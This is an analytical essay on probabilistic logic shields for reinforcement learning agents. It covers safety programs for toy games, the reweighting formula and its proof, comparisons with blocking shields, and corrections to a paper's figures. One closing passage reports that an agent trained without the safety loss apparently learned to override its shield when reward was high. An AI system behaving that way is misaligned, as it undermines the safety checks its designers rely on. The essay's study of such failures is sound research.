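In the last row, the program wrongly treats moving away from an adjacent ghost as no safer than walking into it. It rates both as certain to end in a crash because it assumes that the agent will stop after one step and let the ghost catch up. If the sensor reports this ghost with probability 0.99 and no others, all five actions have a safety of 0.01, so the shield leaves the base policy unchanged. With a perfect sensor, policy safety is zero and the third query is undefined because it requires dividing by zero.

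Jansen and colleagues avoid this in their version of the game by assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible after its first move. An agent that keeps retreating stays ahead of the ghost for both steps.

The sensors' range is also too short for the rules. If a ghost is three cells to the right and the agent moves right, the two can meet within two steps. No sensor covers the ghost's cell, so the program rates the move as safe.

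The program also assumes that the 12 sensor facts are independent, as if each cell could hold a separate ghost, although the easier version of the game has only one. Suppose the sensors place the ghost in one of two nearby cells with probability 0.5 each. Staying put is unsafe in either case, so its safety should be 0. The program instead computes 0.25 because it includes a world with no ghost, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5. A single annotated disjunction over the possible cells would give the right answer.

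The printed program would not run, because it declares the agent's choice as "act" but one of its rules uses the name "action". The experiments probably used a somewhat different program.

### Car Racing

The agent in Car Racing has to complete a lap without driving onto the grass beside the track. It can accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The program declares three sensors, for grass in front, on the left and on the right, and has two rules for ending up on the grass. The first is:

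```
ingrass :- grass(left), not(grass(right)), (act(left); act(accel)).
```

Inside a rule, a semicolon means "or". If there is grass on the left but not on the right, turning left and accelerating both take the car onto the grass. The second rule is the mirror image of the first:

| Grass on the left | Grass on the right | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | none |
| yes | no | turn left, accelerate |
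| no | yes | turn right, accelerate |
| yes | yes | none |

When readings are uncertain, the program weights these four cases by their probabilities. If the probability of grass is 0.7 on the left and 0.1 on the right, turning left has a safety of 1 - 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. Accelerating is slightly less safe, at 0.34, because it is also unsafe in the unlikely case that the only grass is on the right. Turning right has a safety of 0.97.

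Neither rule uses the front sensor. A car that heads straight for the outside of a bend, with track on both sides and grass ahead, can accelerate with a safety of 1. The conference version of the paper also describes a sensor for grass in front, so its absence from the rules may be an oversight. One more rule would be enough to include it:

```
ingrass :- grass(front), act(accel).
```

The program always counts braking and doing nothing as safe. It doesn't represent speed, steering angle or friction, so it can't account for a fast car sliding onto the grass under either action. When there is grass on both sides, the program counts every action as safe, even though the car has probably already left the track. The agent is then free to find its way back, but the shield doesn't help it do so.

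### What the author has to know

A safety program leaves out most of what a full model of the environment contains. It cannot predict the next state, and it contains nothing about the agent's task.

| Game | What the author puts into the program | What a full model would add |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | Where each action leads; fires are dangerous | The map, the remaining stars, the chance of slipping, the rewards |
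| Pacman | The same, and that ghosts move at most one cell per step | How likely each ghost is to move in each direction |
| Car Racing | Which actions lead towards grass on one side | The shape of the track and the physics of the car |

A logic program can be far smaller than the state space it covers. On a 15 by 15 grid with 30 stars, the agent's position and the set of remaining stars alone give about 240 billion states. The Stars program has four sensors and a handful of lines, and it works on any map because it describes cells relative to the agent.

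Yang and colleagues overstate how much their method differs from the shields of Jansen, Hunt and Carr and their co-authors when they say those shields require the full model. For Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues left out of the model whatever didn't affect safety. Doing the same for Stars would leave only the agent's position on a map of 225 cells. The map is the same in every episode and the fires never move, so a designer with access to the map could compute a blocking shield quite easily.

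Writing the safety program doesn't require knowing the map or tracking the agent's position on it. Unlike the abstraction behind a verified shield, the program can also be incomplete, because it offers no guarantee that a missing rule would invalidate. An author can start with a few rough rules and add others later.

Some of the missing knowledge has to come from the sensors instead. Training them requires thousands of images labeled with the correct position of every nearby hazard. Yang and colleagues could generate such images at will because their environments are games. For a real car, people would have to collect and label them.

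## Reweighting actions by their estimated safety

After the safety program rates each action, the shield converts the ratings into new action probabilities. It does this with the third query from the car example, which computes the probability of each action given that the outcome is safe. This takes only one multiplication and one division per action.

### The shielded policy

Bayes' rule converts the probability of staying safe given an action into the probability of the action given that the agent stays safe. Applied to the base policy π, it gives the shielded policy π⁺:

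$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\;\pi(a \mid s)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}, \qquad P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s) = \sum_{b} P(\text{safe} \mid s,b)\;\pi(b \mid s)$$

The formula multiplies an action's base probability by its action safety, then divides by policy safety so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Yang and colleagues define probabilistic shielding by this formula, whatever kind of model supplies the action safeties.

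A slower procedure gives the same probabilities as the formula. It draws an action from the base policy and keeps it with a probability equal to the action's safety. If the action is discarded, the procedure starts again. Risky actions are therefore rarely kept.

The shield makes an action more likely if its action safety is above policy safety, and less likely if it is below. This threshold is the base policy's average safety rather than a fixed standard. In the car example, policy safety is 0.592 and turning right has an action safety of 0.8, so the probability of turning right rises from 0.2 to 0.27, even though it leads to a crash one time in five.

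### An agent beside lava

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the formula with an agent that may have lava next to it. The sensors give a probability of 0.9 for lava on the right, 0.1 for lava on the left, and 0 for lava above or below. The only danger is moving into lava, so the action safety of each move is 1 minus the sensor reading in that direction. The base policy strongly favours moving right:

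| Action | Base policy | Action safety | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Down | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Up | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.36 | 1 |

The products add up to a policy safety of 0.36. The shielded policy's safety is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.1 + 0.56 × 1, or 0.80, so the estimated chance of stepping into lava falls from 64% to 20%.

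Moving up is as safe as moving down, but its probability stays at zero because the shield can only multiply the base policy's probabilities. For the same reason, a strong enough preference for a dangerous action can outweigh the shield. If the base policy moved right with probability 0.99 and down with probability 0.01, the shielded agent would still move right 91% of the time.

### Why policy safety never falls

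Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the base policy in every state, as measured by the safety program. Write x for the action safety of an action drawn at random from the base policy. The average of x is policy safety, written μ here. The shielded policy multiplies each action's probability by x/μ, so its own policy safety is

$$P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{x_a}{\mu}\,x_a = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}{\mu}$$

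Jensen's inequality applies to any convex function, meaning one whose graph curves upwards. It states that the average of the function's values is at least the function's value at the average. Squaring is convex, so the average of x² is at least μ², and

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}{\mu} \;\ge\; \frac{\mu^2}{\mu} = \mu$$

The proof requires μ to be above zero.

The size of the improvement follows from the same expression. The difference between the average of x² and μ² is the variance of x, which measures how widely the action safeties are spread around their average. Subtracting μ from the new policy safety gives

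$$P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s) - P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^2] - \mu^2}{\mu} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)}{\mu}$$

In the lava example, the average of x² is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.288. Subtracting 0.36² leaves a variance of 0.1584, and dividing by 0.36 gives a gain of 0.44, the rise from 0.36 to 0.80.

The same formula explains why people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. Someone with many friends appears on many people's lists of friends, so averaging over friends counts popular people more often. The shield likewise gives safer actions more weight, and in both cases the average rises by the variance divided by the mean.

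The gain therefore depends on how much the actions differ. For two actions that the base policy chooses equally often, with an average safety of 0.5:

| Action safeties | Policy safety before | Policy safety after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When all actions are equally risky, the shield leaves the policy unchanged, even if each action is almost certain to cause harm. The shield removes all of the estimated risk when every action is either completely safe or completely unsafe and the base policy gives some probability to a safe one. Most cases fall between these two. The shield removes 69% of the estimated risk in the lava example and 42% in the car example.

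Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee to several agents, each with its own shield. They also claim that the shielded policies are strictly safer whenever any agent's base policy breaks its shield's rules. The first row of the table is a counterexample, because the base policy has a policy safety of 0.5 and the shield leaves it unchanged. A strict improvement requires at least one state in which the policy might take actions that differ in safety.

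### What the guarantee leaves open

Chatterji and Acar call the guarantee relative safety because it compares the shielded policy with the base policy and sets no minimum level of safety. They note that it holds in expectation and does not make each step safe. A very dangerous base policy can still be dangerous after shielding. With the 99% preference for moving right, shielding raises policy safety only from 0.11 to 0.18.

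An action keeps some probability unless its action safety or base probability is exactly zero. In the lava example, the agent still moves right 19% of the time, which accounts for most of the remaining risk. The neural sensors that Yang and colleagues trained can't rule an action out completely. Their last layer is a sigmoid, a function whose output lies strictly between 0 and 1, so in principle the predicted probability of a fire never reaches 1.

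*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless claims "strong guarantees" with respect to logical constraints. This claim fits the paper's games better than its lava example, because the agents in the games had perfect sensors. If the sensors in the lava example had reported with certainty that there was lava on the right and nowhere else, the agent would never have moved right.

The shield also does little to reduce small risks, because the formula weights actions by their probabilities of staying safe, which hardly differ when all are close to 1. Suppose that at each step, one action has a 1% risk of a crash and another has a 0.01% risk, and the base policy takes the riskier one 90% of the time. The action safeties are 0.99 and 0.9999, so the shield lowers the riskier action's probability only to 89.9%. Over 100 such steps, the agent has about a 60% chance of crashing, with or without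 the shield. If it always took the safer action, the chance would be about 1%.

Jansen and colleagues' relative threshold handles this case better because it compares the risks themselves. The riskier action is a hundred times as risky as the other, so their shield would block it for any δ above 0.01.

The guarantee also covers only one step at a time. Ascari and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light. Accelerating may be safe now but leave too little room to stop if the light turns red. Raising policy safety in every state can make a whole episode more dangerous, because the shield changes which states the agent reaches.

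Suppose an agent at a fork goes left or right with equal probability. Going right carries a 10% risk now and none afterwards. Going left carries no risk now, but leads to a place where every action has a safety of 0.1. Without a shield, the agent survives with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50. A one-step shield raises the probability of going left to 53%, and can't help once the agent is there because all the actions are equally risky. The probability of survival falls to 0.48. A blocking shield that looked only one step ahead and forbade the 10% risk would reduce it to 0.10. The verified shield in the drone example avoids leading the agent into such places by working backwards from the unsafe states.

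The guarantee applies to the program's estimate of action safety, which may differ from true safety. If the sensors were wrong and the only lava was below the agent, the shield would raise the chance of walking into it from 20% to 56%, even though estimated policy safety would rise from 0.36 to 0.80.

### Comparison with blocking

A blocking shield follows the same formula with every action safety set to either 0 or 1, so it removes the forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the others. If all the sensors and rules are certain, a probabilistic shield therefore produces the same policy as a blocking one.

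In the lava example, a shield that blocks every action with a safety below 0.5 forbids moving right. The agent then moves left with probability 1/3 and down with probability 2/3:

| Rule | Chance of moving right | Policy safety | Chance of surviving ten such states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.70 | 0.36 | less than 0.01% |
| Reweighting | 0.19 | 0.80 | 11% |
| Blocking "right" | 0 | 0.97 | 71% |
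| Permitting only the safest actions | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |

Blocking is clearly safer than reweighting here, by the program's measure. Applying the formula a second time, to the reweighted policy, would raise policy safety to 0.95, and a third round would raise it to 0.97, slightly above the result of blocking. Each round shifts more probability to the safest actions and reduces the influence of the agent's own preferences.

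But blocking isn't safer in every state. The earlier Stars readings, with a fire probability of 0.6 above and 0.4 on the right, make a good test. To run a blocking shield on such readings, Yang and colleagues round each one to 0 or 1. The shield then forbids moving up and treats moving right as completely safe. When the base policy proposes a forbidden action, the shield draws again until it gets a permitted one. For a base policy that moves right 60% of the time and takes each of the other four actions 10% of the time, the results are:

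| Rule | Chance of moving right | Policy safety |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Blocking "up" | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Reweighting | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Blocking makes the agent more likely to move right, despite the 40% chance of a fire there, because part of the probability taken from "up" goes to "right".

A stricter threshold would block both moves, but someone has to choose it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action in every state and then either allows or blocks each one. In a grid with lava and slippery tiles, agents trained with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and both kept violations low. Another test used a threshold of 0. Thresholds this strict block actions whose risk is so small that reweighting would barely change their probability, but they depend on precise risk estimates, which this software calculates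 from a model of the environment.

Any threshold also makes the agent's behaviour change abruptly. If the reading for lava on the right rises from 0.49 to 0.51, a blocking shield with a threshold of 0.5 cuts the probability of moving right from 0.7 to 0. With reweighting, that probability falls only from 0.55 to 0.54. A small sensor error therefore changes the reweighted policy only slightly, whereas under blocking it can determine whether an action is allowed.

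If every action falls below a fixed threshold, a blocking shield needs a further rule for what to do next. Reweighting still produces a policy as long as at least one action that the base policy might take has a safety above zero. However, it usually changes the agent's behaviour more often than blocking does. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* leaves every permitted choice unchanged, while reweighting alters the policy whenever the actions it might take differ in safety.

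Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, compare soft and hard shields using a different soft rule. Their agents adapt to new tasks from their recent experience without changing their network's parameters. Each agent has a cost budget for the episode, and a neural network predicts how much cost each action will eventually lead to. When the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, the soft shield multiplies each action's probability by

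$$e^{-z}, \qquad z = \max(0,\; \text{predicted cost} - \text{remaining budget})$$

and rescales the results. An action predicted to exceed the budget by 2 units keeps about 14% of its weight, while one predicted to stay within the budget keeps all of it. The hard version forbids every action predicted to exceed the budget, and if none remain, it picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Kwon and colleagues prefer the soft version because it keeps every candidate action possible and avoids sensitive thresholds. But the two versions achieved similar combinations of reward and safety in most of their test environments. This result may not carry over to probabilistic logic shields, which use a different formula and penalize even small risks. It also comes from agents that had finished training. Yang and colleagues expect reweighting to help during training as well, because the agent can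 learn through the shield.

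## Training a neural policy through the shield

A shield changes what the agent does, so it also changes the experience the agent learns from. If the training rule leaves out the shield, it updates the base policy as if that policy alone had chosen the actions. Yang and colleagues call this a policy mismatch. To remove it, they designed the probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG), which includes the shield's effect when updating the network.

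### The policy mismatch

The simplest way to train with a blocking shield is to leave the learning algorithm alone. The base policy proposes actions until the shield accepts one, and the agent carries it out. The algorithm then updates the base policy as if it had chosen that action unaided:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The actions come from the shielded policy π⁺, but the logarithm contains the base policy π.

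Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give a small example. They study masks that stop a game-playing agent from making illegal moves, which work mathematically like blocking shields. A network gives each of four actions a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. All four scores are equal, so each action has a base probability of 0.25. The mask forbids the third action, which leaves the others with 1/3 each. The agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. The update then changes the scores in these proportions:

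| Policy in the logarithm | Action 1 (taken) | Action 2 | Action 3 (blocked) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | +0.75 | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.25 |
| Shielded policy | +0.67 | -0.33 | 0 | -0.33 |

Every action in this example earns the same reward, so the agent has nothing to learn. The updates average to zero over the three permitted actions when the logarithm contains the shielded policy, but not when it contains the base policy. With the base policy, the blocked action's score falls by 0.25 on average, and each of the others rises by 0.08. If the reward were -1, the blocked action's score would rise instead, although the agent has never tried it.

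The two updates differ by one term. Taking the logarithm of the formula for the shielded policy and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi^+_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log P_{\pi_\theta}(\text{safe} \mid s)$$

The last term does not depend on the agent's action. If Ψ is the exact advantage, measured against the shielded policy's average, its mean in every state is zero, so the extra term cancels out and the mismatch is harmless on average. In practice, the agent's estimates are inexact, especially early in training. PPO adds another difference because, from its second pass over a batch onwards, the base and shielded policies have different probability ratios.

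Yang and colleagues make a stronger argument. They point out that the update is off-policy, meaning it uses one policy's actions to improve another. Such methods are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the acting policy sometimes takes every action the learning policy might take, and a shield that blocks actions violates this condition. But the condition matters mainly for an agent that will later act without its shield. If the shield stays in place, the agent doesn't need to learn the value of the blocked actions.

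An experiment by Huang and Ontañón fits the milder view. They trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game, on maps of four sizes. The mismatched update reached about the same final return as the correct one on three of the maps and a higher return on the smallest. But it took longer to reach those returns, and the policy changed far more with each update.

| Map size | Share of training needed to solve the task, correct update | The same, mismatched update |
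|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 9% | 12% |
| 10 by 10 | 11% | 14% |
| 16 by 16 | 11% | 31% |
| 24 by 24 | 18% | 49% |

Other kinds of shield cause related problems. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) considers filters that replace every unsafe proposal with a fixed fallback action. The executed action then no longer depends on the policy's proposal, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. *SafeExplorer* (2026) considers a recovery policy that takes over in certain states. It leaves the recovery policy's steps out of the sum of gradients but still counts the rewards of the whole episode, and it proves that the resulting gradient is unbiased. This works because the takeover depends only on the state. When a shield evaluates individual actions, the update needs the shielded policy's probabilities.

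### The shielded policy gradient

PLPG uses these probabilities. The first part of the method puts the shielded policy in both places:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi^+_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Computing this requires knowing how the shielded policy changes with the network's parameters, which ProbLog can calculate because its answers are differentiable. For a softmax policy, multiplying an action's probability by its safety and rescaling is the same as adding the logarithm of its safety to its score. A safety of 1 adds nothing, a safety of 0.1 subtracts 2.3, and a safety of 0 removes the action. The network learns with these adjustments in place. Ascari and colleagues note that any policy-gradient method can use the shielded policy and keep its own learning objective.

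Blocking shields can also use this gradient. Huang and Ontañón had proved this before Yang and colleagues wrote that such shields cannot use it because they are not differentiable. A mask of zeros and ones may change abruptly from one state to the next, but it doesn't depend on the policy network's parameters. Within any one state, the masked policy is therefore a smooth function of those parameters, and its gradient is a valid policy gradient. The only requirement is that the training code has access to the full set of actions the shield permits, because whether the shield accepted the latest proposal is not enough information.

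A blocking shield can therefore avoid the mismatch too. Differentiability would have given PLPG a clearer advantage if Yang and colleagues had not frozen the sensor network, because rounding the readings to 0 or 1 stops the gradient from reaching the sensors.

The shielded policy gradient has a weakness when safety is uncertain. Suppose the sensors report a fire on the right with probability 0.9, but the agent moves right anyway and is rewarded for finding a star. The update then makes moving right more likely. If this happens often enough, the base policy's preference for moving right can grow until it outweighs the shield.

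### The safety loss

To prevent this, Yang and colleagues add a safety loss, the negative logarithm of the shielded policy's safety:

$$L(s) = -\log P_{\pi^+_\theta}(\text{safe} \mid s)$$

The loss is 0 when policy safety is 1, 0.01 when it is 0.99, 0.22 when it is 0.8 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The losses over an episode add up to the negative logarithm of the product of the policy safeties. If the risks are independent, that product is the program's estimate of the chance of getting through every step unharmed.

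The complete PLPG update subtracts the gradient of this loss, weighted by a coefficient α that the designer chooses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi^+_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \log \tfrac{1}{P_{\pi^+_\theta}(\text{safe} \mid s_t)}\Big]$$

For a softmax policy with exact advantages, the average change in the score of action a in a given state is proportional to

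$$\pi^+(a)\,\Big[A(a) + \alpha\Big(\frac{x_a}{S} - 1\Big)\Big]$$

Here A(a) is the advantage, x_a is the action safety, and S is the safety of the shielded policy. The safety loss therefore acts like a bonus for actions that are safer than average and a penalty for those that are less safe. In the earlier lava example, S is 0.8:

| Action | Shielded probability | Action safety | Bonus or penalty |
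|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.25 | 0.9 | +0.125α |
| Right | 0.19 | 0.1 | -0.875α |
| Down | 0.56 | 1 | +0.25α |

On average, the update encourages moving right only if the advantage of doing so exceeds 0.875α. The coefficient α sets how heavily the update penalizes risk, and the designer still has to choose it, much like the size of a penalty in the reward. But the safety program calculates its penalty in advance, whereas a penalty in the reward takes effect only after a violation.

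Unlike a penalty in the reward, however, the safety loss covers only the current step. It compares the actions available in a state but doesn't discourage the agent from entering a dangerous state. At the fork described earlier, where the left branch is safe at first but nearly always fatal later, the loss favours going left.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) combines similar components for agents with continuous actions. Gradients pass through its safety filter, and an additional loss trains the policy to propose actions close to those the filter would choose. The filter then makes fewer and smaller corrections, which reduces the mismatch.

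### Learning from actions the agent did not take

With an ordinary policy gradient, the agent learns about rewards only from the actions it takes. The safety loss also uses the program's estimates for all the other actions. Each time the agent is next to the lava, the loss lowers the score for moving right, even if the agent moved down. The agent can therefore learn to avoid the lava without stepping into it, which Yang and colleagues present as a significant advantage over blocking shields.

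But the formula above is proportional to the action's shielded probability, so it is zero for an action with a safety of zero, which the shield removes. Neither part of PLPG changes such an action's score directly. The agent can thus learn from actions it didn't take, but only those the shield still allows. Chatterji and Acar describe the benefit more exactly: agents learn from unsafe actions under soft constraints.

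This gap does no harm while the shield is in place, but it means the base policy may be unsafe without it. Yang and colleagues note that PLPG trains the base policy to make the shielded policy as good as possible. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from trained agents, returns fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the two largest, and the agents attempted many illegal moves.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, attribute this failure to the fact that a masked action produces no gradient, so the network isn't trained to distinguish states where the action is allowed from states where it isn't. They add an output that learns to predict which actions are allowed. An agent scored 43.2 with these predictions and 43.9 with the true mask.

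They also found that an agent trained without a mask may learn to avoid an action where it is useless and then avoid it where it is essential, because the same network parameters serve all states. For example, an agent that has learned not to descend in corridors may not descend when it reaches a staircase. PLPG's safety loss also lowers the scores of risky actions through shared parameters, so it could have a similar side effect.

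### The convergence claim

Yang and colleagues state that PLPG converges to an optimal policy if it has perfect safety information in all states. They argue that, with perfect information, the shielded policy never takes an unsafe action, so the safety loss is zero and only the shielded policy gradient remains. This gradient has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, so the policy gradient theorem (Richard Sutton and colleagues, 2000) applies.

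That theorem gives a formula for the gradient and shows that, under certain conditions, following it leads to a point where the gradient is zero. Such a point is typically a local optimum, where no small change to the policy would improve the return, but it isn't necessarily the best policy. An agent in Stars might settle on a route that collects the nearest stars, although a completely different route would collect them all. Deep reinforcement learning usually doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, which include step sizes that shrink over time. The 2023 experiments, for example, used PPO with a fixed learning rate. The paper's abstract more defensibly claims that PLPG has the same convergence guarantees as the algorithm it is added to.

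The assumption of perfect information must also cover the rules as well as the sensors. In the car example, accelerating still has a safety of 0.1 when a perfect sensor detects an obstacle in front, because the rule itself contains a probability. Every state must also have at least one safe action, but under the printed Pacman program, no action is safe when a ghost is next to the agent.

When all these assumptions hold, every action has a safety of 0 or 1, and the probabilistic shield behaves exactly like a blocking one. Huang and Ontañón's result implies that a blocking shield with the correct update then has the same guarantee. The proof thus doesn't cover uncertain hazards, which are the reason for using a probabilistic shield.

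The goal is less clear under uncertainty, because the two versions of the paper define it differently. In the preprint, the goal is to find the best policy among those with a policy safety of 1 in every state. In the conference version, it is to maximise a weighted sum of policy safety and return, which permits some risk if the reward is large enough. Neither version proves convergence under uncertainty.

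In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) tested a loose adaptation of PLPG on simulated robots. Their shield uses a learned model to simulate possible futures and hands control to a cautious backup policy if the risk is too high. In an early version, control appeared to pass back and forth between the two policies, because the main policy had no information about safety and kept heading for the same hazard. Goodall and Belardinelli tried several ways to give it this information, including a simple cost penalty and a version of PLPG that also scales each action's return by its estimated safety.

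| Method, first robot task | Return after 1 million steps | Violations after 1 million steps | Return after 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield with simple cost penalty | 17.3 | 9,354 | 16.6 |
| Shield with adapted PLPG | 17.8 | 13,937 | 19.5 |
| Lagrangian penalty, no shield | 19.2 | 24,996 | 19.7 |

After the shorter runs, adapted PLPG had more violations than the simple penalty on this task and two others. In the long training run, training with the simple penalty appeared to diverge, while adapted PLPG remained stable. Goodall and Belardinelli write that more work is needed to establish what convergence guarantees, if any, their version has.

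### The 2023 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the original PLPG in an easier and a harder version of each of their three games. The harder versions add slipping to Stars, a second ghost to Pacman and more curves to the track in Car Racing. They repeated each run of 600,000 steps with five random seeds.

The experiments compared PLPG with PPO without a shield, VSRL, and ε-VSRL. VSRL is the blocking shield from the earlier Stars comparison, which rounds the sensor readings and redraws forbidden actions. It is named after the shield by Hunt and colleagues but uses PLPG's rules and sensors, so it lacks the verified model of motion behind the original's guarantee. ε-VSRL is a variant that accepts any proposed action with a small probability ε. The experiments did not include shields that need a full model of the environment.

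Return and violations are both scaled to a range of roughly 0 to 1. The return is the average over the last 100 episodes:

| Return | PPO | VSRL, perfect sensors | PLPG, perfect sensors | VSRL, noisy sensors | ε-VSRL, noisy sensors | PLPG, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, no slipping | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Stars, slipping | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
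| Pacman, one ghost | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Car Racing, smoother | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Car Racing, curvier | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The violations cover the whole of training:

| Violations | PPO | VSRL, perfect sensors | PLPG, perfect sensors | VSRL, noisy sensors | ε-VSRL, noisy sensors | PLPG, noisy sensors |
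|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, no slipping | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars, slipping | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curvier | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
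| Average | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

In the easier version of Stars, a violation score of 1 stands for 15,000 crashes. PPO crashed about 13,500 times, or once every 44 steps, while PLPG with noisy sensors crashed about 150 times. In Pacman with one ghost, where a score of 1 stands for 7,000 violations, PLPG reduced violations only from about 6,400 to 4,550.

With perfect sensors, PLPG had the fewest violations in every game, tying with VSRL in the easier version of Stars. With noisy sensors, it had the fewest or tied for the fewest in five of the six games. It led less consistently in return, with the highest return in four games with perfect sensors and in three with noisy ones. In the AIhub article, Yang calls the PLPG agent the "safest and most rewarding among all agents", which is true on average with either kind of sensor, but not in every game.

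Most of PLPG's lead over VSRL comes from Car Racing, whose two tracks account for 80% of the difference in average violations with perfect sensors. VSRL did worse there than PPO, which has no shield, because the sensors don't register the car's speed. Across Stars and Pacman, PLPG averages 0.41 violations, only slightly fewer than VSRL's 0.49.

### The published percentages

The paper summarises these results in percentages, but its figures for violations don't match its own table. Recalculating them from the averages gives:

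| PLPG compared with | Published reduction in violations | Difference in points on a 100-point scale | Reduction in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, perfect sensors | 50.2% | 44.2 | 57% |
| VSRL, perfect sensors | 25.7% | 23.7 | 41% |
| PPO, noisy sensors | 51.3% | 45.5 | 58% |
| VSRL, noisy sensors | 24.5% | 22.7 | 41% |
| ε-VSRL, noisy sensors | 13.5% | 13.2 | 29% |

The published figures are closer to differences in points than to percentages, and they understate the relative reduction. The figures for return are also differences in points, and all of them match the table except PLPG's lead over ε-VSRL. The paper gives this lead as 6.7%, but the difference in the table is 2.7 points, so 6.7% is probably a misprint.

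The paper also says that ε-VSRL and PLPG reduce violations in Car Racing by 37.8% and 50.2% compared with PPO. These numbers match its averages over all six games. The table's results for Car Racing alone work out to reductions of 20% for ε-VSRL with noisy sensors and 67% for PLPG with perfect ones. The conference version repeats all these percentages and refers readers to an appendix for the detailed results, but the appendix no longer contains the table.

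### Each part on its own

Yang and colleagues also trained agents with only one of PLPG's two parts. The agent with only the safety loss must have had some other way to learn from reward, since it achieved a return of 1.00 on the smoother track. It was presumably an ordinary PPO agent with the loss added and no reweighting. The averages over the six games are:

| Training | Return, perfect sensors | Violations, perfect sensors | Return, noisy sensors | Violations, noisy sensors |
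|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the safety loss | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Only the shielded policy gradient | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

Combining the shielded policy gradient with the safety loss is safest on average, but the shielded policy gradient alone gets more reward. Which part matters more for safety depends on the game. In Pacman with one ghost and perfect sensors, the safety loss alone left violations at 0.89, close to PPO's 0.92, while the shielded policy gradient alone reduced them to 0.65. On the smoother track, the safety loss alone left violations at 0.14, compared with 0.58 for the shielded policy gradient alone.

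The clearest evidence for the safety loss comes from the easier version of Stars with noisy sensors. With only the shielded policy gradient, the agent reached a return of 0.95 but crashed about 4,350 times. Adding the loss cut the crashes to about 150 and the return to 0.74. Without the loss, the agent had apparently learned to override the shield when the reward was high enough.

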